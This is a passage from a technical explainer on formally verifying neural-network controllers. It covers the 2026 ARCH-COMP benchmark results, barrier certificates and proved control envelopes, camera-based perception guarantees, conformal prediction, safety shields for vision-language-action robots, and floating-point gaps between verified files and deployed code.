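ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition that compares tools on closed-loop problems. In the 2026 edition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, including the cruise-control problem with the five-layer network from the first section (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

The plant has six state variables: a position, a speed and an acceleration for each car. The leader starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road and the follower between 10 and 11, so the gap is at least 79 metres. The leader is travelling at 32 to 32.2 metres per second and the follower at 30 to 30.2. The leader then receives a command to brake at 2 metres per second squared, which takes effect gradually, as in a real car. For the next five seconds, the gap must satisfy the formula from the section on writing rules:

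*d* ≥ 10 + 1.4*v*

At the follower's highest starting speed, this requires 52.3 metres. The network issues a command every tenth of a second, so a proof has to follow the set through 50 commands.

All four tools prove the property, in times from 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. The result is correct but weaker than it sounds, because a controller that did not respond to the leader at all would also pass. Over five seconds, the slowest leader in the starting set covers about 139 metres, while a follower holding 30.2 metres per second would cover 151. Even from the smallest starting gap, that follower would end about 67 metres behind, more than the required 52.3. It would break the rule between six and seven seconds after the braking began, and hit the leader after about ten. The proof establishes that the network does nothing dangerous in the first five seconds, but it does not cover the next five.

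### What the tools could prove in 2026

The table gives the time in seconds each tool took to prove a property. A dash means Sasaki and colleagues list no result.

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × units | Seconds covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Driving a simple car to a target | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
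| Quadrotor reaching a height | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | undecided | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | undecided | – | undecided | – |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 | 411.6 | 134.9 | not proved | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, settled 21 of its 23 cases, proving 14 and finding violations in seven. CROWN-Reach extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN with Taylor models for the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models, while immrax, from Georgia Tech, is built mainly on interval methods.

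How a network was trained can matter more than its size. The two navigation networks have the same architecture and the same task, to reach a goal without touching an obstacle. Training adjusted the second network's weights using sets of nearby states instead of single points. CORA verified the second network about 180 times faster than the first. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 boxes for the first network and only 25 for the second.

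The docking benchmark remains unsolved. Its rule limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this rule being nonlinear. The margin is also small, because in the worst starting state the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. A small over-approximation is therefore enough to make the proof fail. Simulated runs look safe, and JuliaReach can prove the rule if the range of starting speeds is halved.

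In the aircraft benchmark, nine networks give advice about climbing and descending, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has five layers of 20 units. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. The rule requires the aircraft to stay at least 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. The pilot follows the advice but can choose how sharply to respond. If the pilot always picks the middle option, the rule holds for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and fails for 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always picks the option that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder, the rule holds only for 19.5.

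At 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft loses about 37 feet before its descent stops, even with the sharpest pull-up in the benchmark. It has at most 33 feet to spare, so no network could have kept the rule from there. The single success under the "worst" pilot does not prove that the network keeps the rule for every pilot. Choosing the closest approach at each second need not give the worst sequence, because a different choice might have led the network to give worse advice later.

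Whether a network keeps the rule can also depend on when it acts, even if the physics stays the same. In a pendulum benchmark, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the rule for a network that acts every 0.05 seconds and holds its command constant in between. For the same network and physics, immrax found a violation, but it can only model a network that acts continuously, so the results do not contradict each other.

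Progress is slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks as the 2026 competition. The tools that returned in 2026 proved essentially the same results, though JuliaReach cut one proof from 40 minutes to 14. No network in the competition has more than about a thousand units or more than five hidden layers, and the end-to-end networks that drive cars are far larger.

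### Repairing a controller that fails

Blocking the command just before a violation is often useless, as with the aircraft sinking at 28.5 feet per second, because the mistake may lie many steps earlier. Retraining can fix the mistake, but it changes the network everywhere and may introduce new failures.

Kresse and colleagues propose a method called ReachECO that uses the failed analysis to repair the controller. It applies to controllers that divide the possible states into cells and give one fixed command in each. When the reachable set includes an unsafe state, the method searches for another command that would have led to a safe continuation. If there is none, it goes back a step and searches again, now requiring safety for one more step. Once it finds a set of changes that don't conflict, it alters only the affected cells and resumes the verification. If it reaches the starting states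 without finding a repair, it reports "unknown". The method repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, two-dimensional docking and a simple car.

### Proofs without a time limit

A car's journey has no fixed length, so a rule about following distance should hold for as long as the car drives. Reachability analysis can sometimes prove this. If the set of states reachable at one step lies inside the set from the step before, later steps can add no new states, and Kresse and colleagues then count the controller as safe for ever. In practice the computed set often keeps growing. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) say that the guarantees from reachability tools rarely extend beyond a few hundred time steps.

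The usual alternative is to find a quantity whose change over a single step proves the property for all time. For stability, which means that the machine settles at a target, this quantity is a Lyapunov function. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. In the speed example above, the target is 29 metres per second, and (*v* − 29)² is a Lyapunov function. Each step multiplies *v* − 29 by 0.8, and therefore the function by 0.64. This proves that the speed settles at 29, whereas interval arithmetic produced a range of 3,600 metres per second.

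A barrier certificate does the same for safety. Suppose the leader drives steadily, the follower can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and *c* is the closing speed, counted as zero if the gap is growing. The follower needs *c*²/10 metres to stop closing, which leaves a margin of:

*M* = *d* − *c*²/10

*M* is a barrier certificate if three conditions hold:

- *M* is positive in every starting state.
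- *M* is zero or negative in every collision. This is true because *d* is then zero.
- Whenever *M* is positive, the network's command keeps it positive until the next command.

A machine that meets all three conditions never collides, however long it runs. Only the third condition involves the network, and it concerns one step. Li and colleagues show how to check conditions of this kind with α,β-CROWN. They combine the network, the plant equations and the certificate into one function, and α,β-CROWN checks whether that function has the required sign throughout a region.

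A Lyapunov function can't get any smaller at the target, so the example tolerates an error of one millionth per step. The proof therefore shows that the function falls to about one hundred-thousandth, not to zero. The proof also holds only if the machine starts where it cannot leave the region that the tool checked.

Finding the certificate is the hard part. For the following car, engineers can get a candidate from the physics. For a complicated machine, researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate and then try to verify it. Fink, Adiego and colleagues discuss this approach in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review of methods for CERN's accelerators and cooling plants. They find it attractive for tasks such as temperature control, but describe building valid certificates for large networks as an open research problem.

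### Staying inside a proved envelope

Engineers have proved many control strategies safe by hand. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer reuse those proofs in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines which commands are safe in each state without choosing between them.

For the following car, an envelope might always permit full braking and permit any other command only if the car could still stop in time after following it for one control period. Suppose the gap is 11.2 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, with a control period of 0.1 seconds. If the car coasts, it uses 1 metre of the gap and then needs 10 metres to brake, for a total of 11 metres, so the envelope permits coasting. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it uses 1.01 metres and the closing speed rises to 10.2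 metres per second. Braking then takes another 10.4 metres, for a total of 11.41 metres, so the envelope forbids accelerating.

First, a person uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that any controller that stays inside the envelope of safe commands is safe forever. KeYmaera X handles continuous motion directly, so this proof also covers the moments between commands. VerSAILLE then derives a condition on the network alone, that its command must lie inside the envelope in every state the first proof covers. If a network verifier proves that the network meets this condition, the guarantee of permanent safety applies to the network too. The network can still output the most comfortable or economical of the safe commands.

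The derived property usually contains squares and products, as the braking distance above does, and ordinary network verifiers can't handle them. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second program that replaces these terms with straight-line approximations, passes the resulting simpler questions to an existing verifier, and checks any apparent counterexample against the exact formula.

They tested a larger version of the networks for climbing and descending, with six layers of 45 units, against an envelope from earlier research. With an intruder in level flight, two of the eight networks passed and six failed. The two that passed are used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend", and each proof took about 20 minutes. In one failure, the advisory to climb is followed by an advisory to descend, and the two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. For one network, the program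 listed 49,428 separate regions of failure. The two networks that passed with a level intruder failed when the intruder was climbing or descending.

Another of their controllers, which steered an airship in gusty wind, did very well on average in tests. Verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its operating conditions, because certain unlikely gusts would make it fail. Testing with randomly chosen wind had not revealed this.

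The approach has limits. The largest networks have 270 units. The approach also requires an existing envelope, and if that envelope is stricter than necessary, a network can leave it without ever causing a collision. In the cruise-control example, the guarantee has no time limit, but it assumes that the car in front drives at constant speed. It therefore doesn't cover a lead car that brakes, a case the ARCH-COMP benchmark does cover.

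### Joining the two proofs

VerSAILLE uses different programs to produce two proofs, one about the network and one about the machine. According to Daggitt and colleagues, people have so far joined the two on paper, which can introduce mistakes. For example, a network might take inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the proof about the machine used metres instead, the conclusion could be false even though both proofs were correct.

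Vehicle is a language in which an engineer writes the property the network must have once. Vehicle translates this specification into a training objective, a query for a network verifier, and a statement for any of four theorem provers. A proof in the theorem prover must then show that every controller with this property keeps the machine safe.

Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the wind changes by at most 1 unit, and a sensor reports the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25. The network reads the latest report *x* and the one before it, *y*, and its output *N* changes the car's sideways speed:

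position(next) = position + speed + wind(next)

speed(next) = speed + *N*

The required property is that, whenever both reports are between −3.25 and 3.25:

−1.25 < *N* + 2*x* − *y* < 1.25

A network with this property outputs roughly *y* − 2*x*. Substituting that into the equations of motion cancels the old position, speed and wind. The next position is the sum of the latest change in the wind (at most 1), sensor errors (at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75) and the network's deviation from *y* − 2*x* (less than 1.25). These add up to less than 3, so a car on a road that extends 3 units to each side stays on it. The sensor's next report of the position is off by at most 0.25, so it lies between −3.25 and 3.25, and the property applies again at the next step and every step after it. The tools at ARCH-COMP could follow this car for a fixed number of steps, but this argument covers every step.

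Daggitt and colleagues also proved that a device controlled by a network with layers of 128 and 64 units never raises the concentration of an antibiotic in a patient's blood above a safe limit. For the network itself, they proved that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose stays below the limit. The rest of the proof, about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq, uses calculus to show that this property keeps the concentration within the limit for any number of doses.

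In all these examples, the theorem prover assumes the network's property without checking it, so an error in Vehicle or in the network verifier would go unnoticed. Proof certificates like those described in the previous section could address this problem, and Daggitt and colleagues plan to use them.

### The model is not the road

The first section showed how worn tyres can stop a correct proof from holding for the real machine, and the same objection applies to every proof here. Kresse and colleagues, for example, assume that their computed sets include everything the true system could do.

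Assuming ideal conditions weakens a proof of safety more than it weakens a counterexample. Bak and Tran accept that a real collision-avoidance system must cope with intruders that manoeuvre, slow pilots and noisy sensors. But if a system causes collisions under ideal conditions, worse conditions won't reliably prevent them. A proof that the system is safe under ideal conditions doesn't show that it is safe under worse ones.

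One way to handle uncertainty is to include it in the model. The proof then covers every value for the wind or the brakes within stated bounds, even if those values change from moment to moment. *Closing the Loop* formally defines a system to include a set of disturbances that can push the state at every step. The tool has to add that set each time, so the reachable set grows faster and the proof becomes harder.

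For the crosswind car, larger wind changes leave less room for network error. The road allows 3 units, and sensor errors use 0.75 of them. If the wind can change by up to 1, the network may deviate by 1.25. If the wind can change by up to 1.5, the network may deviate by only 0.75, so it needs more precise training. If the wind can change by more than 2.25, this proof fails for every network, however well trained. The car's owner then has to widen the road, improve the sensor or avoid driving in storms.

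People also need to check what a disturbance bound covers. In the benchmark where a controller drives a simple car to a target, the acceleration has an error of up to 0.0001, far smaller than the error in any real car. JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover an error that varies during the run.

The other reply is to check the model against data. An engineer records real runs, uses the model to predict each state from the one before, and compares the prediction with what happened. Suppose the model predicts a speed of 29.80 metres per second after a tenth of a second, and the car is doing 29.85. The model's acceleration was too low by 0.5 metres per second squared. If the proof allowed for an error of 0.3, this measurement refutes the model, and the engineer must widen the bound and run the proof again.

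Measurements can refute a bound but not prove it. If 3,000 independent emergency stops all stay within the bound, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one such stop in 1,000 would exceed it. That confidence applies only to stops like those in the sample, so tests on dry roads don't support conclusions about icy ones. A guarantee that relies on a measured bound is therefore also only statistical, even if every later step is proved.

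Both replies work well for tyres and wind, because physics limits how much these can vary and instruments can measure the variation. They work less well for people. This section's three models of other traffic are a leader that brakes gently, a leader that never brakes and an intruder that flies straight, and none of them describes a driver who cuts in. A designer who let the other car do anything physically possible could not prove any controller safe in traffic, so the model needs assumptions about other drivers, like those in RSS.

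## When the rule depends on what a camera sees

A verifier can't check an end-to-end network against the school-bus formula because nobody has mathematically defined which images show a signalling bus. The bus may be distant, wet, lit from behind or half hidden by a van, and each of these conditions changes thousands of pixel values.

Simpler objects raise the same problem. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that checking a camera-steered aircraft directly would require them to define every image that looks like a runway. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, consider it unrealistic to specify even lane markings by pixel colours. A program that could test images against such a definition would be a perfect detector,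 and engineers could use it instead of the trained one.

### Why robustness to small pixel changes is not enough

A local robustness proof covers only slight changes to each pixel, and allowing larger changes doesn't make it a proof that the car responds correctly to buses. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, that a bus's red lamps measure 0.9 when lit and 0.6 when unlit, and that a passing cloud darkens the whole picture by up to 0.3. If every pixel may change by 0.3, the proof must cover the darker picture, but also a picture of the same bus with its lamps off, when the car may drive on. A network that gave the same answer for all the pictures covered would be ignoring the lamps. If pixels may change by only 0.01, the proof covers neither the unlit lamps nor the darkening caused by the cloud.

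Katz and colleagues note that pixel noise also fails to represent skid marks on a runway. Skid marks and clouds change many pixels together in a pattern, which a separate limit on each pixel can't describe.

Researchers therefore avoid defining the images directly. Some model the camera and use the model to derive a range of images from a range of physical situations. Others leave images out of the proof and describe only how far the perception system's estimate may differ from the true value.

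### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues studied a network that steers a taxiing Cessna using a camera on its wing. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance *p* from the centre line in metres and its heading error *θ*, and a formula sets the steering angle to −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*. To replace the camera, they trained a second network, the generator, to produce a runway image for any given *p* and *θ*. Two further inputs, called latent variables, account for differences between images taken at the same *p* and *θ*, such as whether a painted dash is in view. The generator was trained against a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from those in the training set. Together, the two form a generative adversarial network (GAN).

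Joining the generator to the steering network gives one network that takes four inputs and outputs a steering angle. The 128 pixels become an internal layer, so the reachability methods for small controllers apply. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. When the aircraft started on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds. For some starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, the analysis could not rule out that the aircraft would leave the runway.

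The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator learned from 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the images were reduced from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey, and a smaller network that imitated the original generator replaced it. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the latent variables after their first results, because extreme values often produced unrealistic images. They measured how close the generator could come to each training image, which is a sensible check but can't reveal a kind of image missing from the training set, such as a runway under snow.

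In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) applied the idea to a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Using a GAN that produced 32 × 32-pixel greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. The best earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The work took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

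Most of those collisions have little to do with vision. The benchmark's car brakes at up to 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. In nearly a third of the starting states, the car is too close to stop in time, whatever the network sees.

A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather conditions a proof over their range covers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) calls them harmful to verification for this reason and removes them, leaving one image for each state. Akinwande and colleagues object that removing them also removes the variation that makes the problem hard. The latent variables in their own generator represent physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof over a range of values covers a stated range of conditions. Using this generator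 with colour images, they have settled 82% of the cells so far, and nearly all the rest are still unanalysed.

To get that result, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one. The replacement estimates distance less accurately, with an average error of 0.38 metres against the original's 0.17. But in a comparison limited to about 10 hours of computing, the method verified 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with the original. A manufacturer might therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one it can verify. The researchers also trained and tested their generators on simulated images, and they acknowledge that nothing formally connects a generator to the real camera.

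### A geometric model of the camera

For an object of known shape, the equations of an ideal pinhole camera determine where each point appears in the image, so a verifier can model the camera without training an image generator. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) did this in *NNLander-VeriF* to check a network that lands an aircraft. They represented the runway by its two long edges and turned a pixel on if an edge crossed it. ReLU units can compute this test exactly, so they built the camera as a network with calculated weights and connected it to the controller. The camera network used 68 units per pixel for each runway edge. With black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, checking each region of aircraft states took 76 seconds on average. They found that the controller avoided a specified dangerous combination of position, height and pitch. The camera model leaves out image noise and everything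 in the scene except the runway.

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) works in the opposite direction, from a real image to every camera position and angle that could have produced it. A program first divides the possible positions and angles into boxes and computes which pixels a known target could occupy for each box. When an image arrives, the program discards the boxes that don't fit it and narrows the rest. In 138 real images of a road sign, the true position and angle always lay inside the computed set. After basic noise removal, that set averaged about 1% of the original range, and computing it took about two seconds.

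This guarantee applies to the current image and doesn't depend on a trained network. It assumes that the target is visible, that the camera detects its edges reliably, and that noise affects at most 1% of the pixels, a limit the researchers chose from their data. It is better suited to targets with standard shapes, such as road signs and runway markings, than to children, whose shapes vary.

*Abstract Rendering* (2025) handles more complicated scenery by starting from a three-dimensional reconstruction of a place, which software can build from photographs. It computes bounds on every image a camera could take from a given range of positions. Those bounds cover only the reconstructed scene, so they don't account for objects that arrive later, such as a bus.

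### Counting perception errors

A probabilistic model represents perception by how often it is wrong, without modelling the images. Engineers run the detector on labelled images and make a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector reports each possible answer in each true situation. These frequencies become probabilities in a Markov chain that also includes the controller and the plant. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the machine breaks its rule. Mitra and colleagues describe studies that did this for an aircraft following a centre line and a car meeting a pedestrian.

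Suppose a detector misses a signalling school bus in 1 frame out of 1,000, and the car fails to stop only if the detector misses the bus three times in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability for any three consecutive frames is:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion

Now suppose the detector misses only because of glare, and low sun blinds the camera throughout 1 approach in 1,000. The detector still misses 1 frame in 1,000, so its confusion matrix is the same. But the probability of three misses in a row is now 1 in 1,000, a million times higher. In an intermediate case, where each miss is followed by another half the time, the probability is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 4,000.

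The model checker calculates correctly in all three cases, so the error would be in the model it is given. Engineers can add glare to the model's states and measure a separate confusion matrix for frames with glare. Mitra and colleagues describe a similar refinement in which error rates depend on the distance to the object. Such refinements work for causes that somebody has thought of and can recognise in the data.

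The measured rates are also uncertain. Ten misses in 10,000 independent frames are consistent with a true rate between about 0.5 and 1.8 per 1,000. Cubing those rates gives between 0.1 and 6 in a billion, even if the misses are independent. The aircraft study computed confidence intervals to allow for this uncertainty. But neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from 20 drives contain much less information than 10,000 separate encounters.

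### Perception contracts

The crosswind car in the previous section stays on the road as long as its position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. That condition is a simple perception contract, a stated relation between the true situation and the perception system's estimate of it. Engineers prove that the machine is safe whenever the contract holds, and separately collect evidence that the perception system satisfies it.

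A contract can allow larger errors where they do no harm. Suppose a car approaches a stopped school bus at 15 metres per second and needs 22.5 metres to stop. It receives a distance estimate every tenth of a second, and brakes to a halt as soon as an estimate is 40 metres or less. The car moves 1.5 metres between estimates, so at least one estimate comes when the bus is between 22.5 and 24 metres away. If every estimate in that stretch is at most 40 metres, the car stops in time. At 24 metres, the sensor can safely overestimate the distance by up to 16 metres. At 100 metres, any error is acceptable under this rule, because at worst the car stops too early.

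The contract can also help set the operating conditions. Mitra and colleagues describe a study of automated landing in which researchers start with a wide range of lighting and sun angles and build a contract from perception data. If they can't prove the landing safe under that contract, they narrow the range and try again. The result is a set of conditions in which the aircraft may land itself.

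Another method starts by assuming that the perception system could output anything, then computes which sequences of outputs would keep the machine safe. Engineers can use the result as a requirement for a detector they haven't trained yet.

A network verifier can't prove that perception satisfies a contract, because the contract refers to the true distance, which isn't among the network's inputs. The evidence has to come from recordings for which somebody measured the true distance independently. Contracts therefore turn the uncertainty into a question that measurements can address, but they don't remove it. They work most naturally for quantities such as distance. A contract for "the lights are flashing" might require a correct report within half a second, and the evidence for it would again be a count of errors.

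### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a bound with a stated confidence, without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution. Engineers set aside *n* runs that they didn't use for training, give each run a score such as its largest distance error, and sort the scores. For a confidence of 1 − *α*, the bound is the *k*-th smallest score, where

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

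With 200 runs and 99% confidence, *k* is 199, so the bound is the second-largest score. If the next run is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 201 places when all the scores are ranked together. Two of those places are above the bound, so the new score has at most a 2 in 201 chance of exceeding it, just under 1%.

The method needs at least 99 runs for 99% confidence, and at least 999,999 for a failure rate of one in a million. If 200 recorded approaches gave a 99% bound of 12 metres on the overestimate in the bus example, the car would satisfy the 16-metre contract in at least 99% of similar approaches. That guarantee is useful for a prototype but unacceptable for a deployed car, which could still pass one signalling school bus in every hundred.

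Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, applied conformal prediction to a simulated robot arm that puts a bowl in a drawer. They shifted its camera by up to a millimetre and turned it by up to a degree in each direction, and measured how much the commanded actions changed. With ordinary training, the 99% bound on the change, calculated from 200 calibration runs, was 0.191 in the robot's action units. Training that also penalised the width of the computed output set lowered the bound to 0.111. On 100 further runs, the bounds held 99% to 100% of the time. To make set calculations practical, they left the large image-reading network unchanged and worked only with the 32 numbers it passes to the small network that picks the actions.

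Their bound limits only how much the action changes, so a robot that always dropped the bowl in the same way would score perfectly. For this reason, they also required the robot to succeed in at least 85% of runs. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies the method directly to failure. A robot handles a bottle while a learned model predicts the probability of a spill. Recorded spills determine how low that probability must be before the robot may act, which keeps the chance of accepting an action that causes a spill below a chosen level.

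All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that the new run could have come from anywhere in the recorded set. A new city, a dirty lens or a different season can break this assumption. The confidence is also an average over all runs. If 5% of journeys take place at dusk, a 99% guarantee can hold even if the car fails on a fifth of those dusk journeys, as long as it succeeds on all the others.

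### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the black bowl in the drawer", and outputs a robot's movements. Developers build VLAs from large models already trained on images and text. Corsi, Kim and Fox point out in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) that such models are far too large for existing verifiers. In 2025 and 2026, researchers instead verified small components attached to a VLA, or provided statistical guarantees for particular decisions.

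Corsi and colleagues separate the robot's controller into two parts. In one version, a VLA called SmolVLA processes the image and the instruction and outputs 16 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A safety module with two layers of 32 units takes these numbers and 11 distances from a laser scanner, and selects whether the robot turns left, turns right or goes forward. The specification forbids certain movements when the scanner detects an obstacle nearby, whatever the 16 numbers are. If the safety module satisfies this specification, no output from the VLA can cause a forbidden movement in those situations.

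The verifier certified 91.2% of the safety module's possible inputs in about 45 minutes. This certificate is weaker than the proofs in earlier sections because the verifier relies on sampling. It is meant to ensure, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified inputs are unsafe. For the remaining inputs, a shield replaces any unsafe action. In simulation, the robot broke the rules in 2.7% of runs without the shield and in none with it, but its success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) suggests that such losses may occur because a corrected action can take the robot into situations unlike those in its training examples.

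On a physical robot, a version without SmolVLA had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without the shield. Eighteen runs are too few to show that the collision rate is low, since a robot that collided in 15% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing all 18 without a collision.

The design works because a laser scanner can measure what the rule is about. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the design excludes rules that depend on understanding an image, such as not placing a glass near the edge of a table. It also excludes the school-bus rule, because distances alone don't show whether the bus's lights are flashing.

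AEGIS, a safety layer described in *VLSA* (2025), covers more kinds of hazard by having a vision-language model identify the obstacles in the scene. It then uses barrier functions, like the barrier certificate in the previous section, to adjust the robot's movements. These functions don't protect objects that the vision-language model overlooks.

*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a program that rewords instructions to help a VLA succeed. The program does not reword an instruction if the predicted benefit is too small. If exchangeability holds, this limits how often the program accepts a rewording that makes the robot do worse at its task.

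Several papers on VLAs use "verification" to mean a check by another trained network. *Pre-VLA* (2026) presents one that examines each short sequence of actions before the robot carries it out. It classified 95.4% of test cases correctly and let through 2% of the invalid ones. A filter like this may well prevent accidents, but a sound verifier would never approve an invalid action.

Zheng and colleagues propose leaving the large model unverified and checking the components and connections around it. Safety rules then refer to objects in the explicit description that perception passes to planning, and engineers can verify the planning software against those rules. The connection between perception and planning has its own specification, which must state units, how long a report remains valid and how uncertain it is, and must allow perception to output "unknown" instead of a guess.

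The school bus formula therefore needs a third case, for when the perception system can't determine whether the lights are flashing. Treating "unknown" as "flashing" protects the children but could leave the car waiting behind a parked bus just because the sun is shining on its lamps. The car could ask a person for help, but that person may also be wrong, as the remote worker in Austin was.

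## Checking the software and hardware that actually run

The proofs in earlier sections apply to a mathematical function described in a file and evaluated with exact arithmetic. The program on a car's chip computes a slightly different function, and this difference is called the implementation gap. The gap is often tiny, but a proof that ignores it doesn't apply to the program the car runs.

### From the verified file to the car

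Developers usually convert a trained network to ONNX, a common file format, and the verifier reads the ONNX file. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes this conversion as largely manual and unverified, and notes that most publications simply assume that a proof about the file extends to the original program. Several things can differ:

- The machine stores numbers with limited precision, commonly 32 bits each and sometimes 16 or 8.
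- The compiler or runtime library may merge layers, or choose a different algorithm for the same operation depending on the workload.
- Parallel hardware adds numbers in an order that can vary from one run to the next.
- Functions such as the exponential come from a mathematical library, and libraries round their results differently.
- Other code prepares the network's inputs and turns its outputs into commands.
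- The program takes time to run, and how long depends on the processor and its other work.
- Later updates can replace any of these, or the network itself.

Mistakes in the surrounding code can do far more damage than rounding. In the crosswind example of Daggitt and colleagues, the network receives the car's position *x* as a scaled value, (*x* + 4)/8. If the car's program divides by 8 without first adding 4, a position of 3, at the edge of the road, reaches the network as 0.375, which is the correct scaled value for −1. The network then steers as if the car were one unit to the other side of the centre, and drives it off the road. Their specification includes the scaling formula, which is good practice, but someone still has to check that the car's program uses it.

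Late commands can be just as serious. In the earlier control-envelope example, a car with a gap of 11.2 metres could coast for a tenth of a second because coasting and then braking took only 11 metres. If a busy processor delivers the next command 0.05 seconds late, the car needs another half metre, or 11.5 metres in total, and hits the car ahead. Engineers usually handle this by finding the longest time the program can take and including that delay in the plant model. They can calculate this limit for a simple processor that runs nothing else. On a shared graphics processor, they may have only measurements, and the slowest run in a test may not be the slowest possible.

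### Why the order of additions matters

Double precision, the usual 64-bit number format, keeps 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, about 9 quadrillion, but only every second one just above that. The number 2⁵³ + 1 falls in a gap, and the standard rounding rule turns it back into 2⁵³. Therefore:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

The numbers inside a network are much smaller, but the same thing happens in their last digits. A unit may add hundreds of products, and a graphics processor splits that sum into parts and can combine them in different orders.

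Rounding can also break a property outright. The activation function SoftSign, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), never decreases as *x* increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a case where the output of the 32-bit program does. The program returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for an input of about 15.000003. The drop is harmless in itself, but it violates any rule that a larger input must never lower the output, so such a rule should include a small tolerance.

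In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate published verification methods. They chose images for which a complete verifier could only just prove that a classifier was robust, then found permitted changes that made the running classifier give a different answer. They tested five implementations of convolution, the main operation in image networks, and had to search for counterexamples to each one separately because the patterns of error differed.

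### Bounding the ideal network or the deployed one

Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the final range is certain to contain the exact mathematical output. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness and distinguish it from practical soundness, which requires the range to contain every output that the deployed network can produce.

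For the sum above, a verifier that computes (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 has nothing to round and reports exactly 1. This is correct for the ideal sum, but a machine that computes (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ returns 0. If the verifier had used that second order, it would have bounded 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the final result between 0 and 2, which includes both machines' results.

Szász and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If a machine may add in any order, then for some sums, interval arithmetic in one order misses a result that another order produces. More elaborate bounding methods have the same weakness, because on a plain sum they do essentially the same calculation. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't reliably give the lowest possible result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme results is NP-hard. They also proved that if the machine always adds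 in one known order, the interval computed in that order and with the same number format contains the deployed result.

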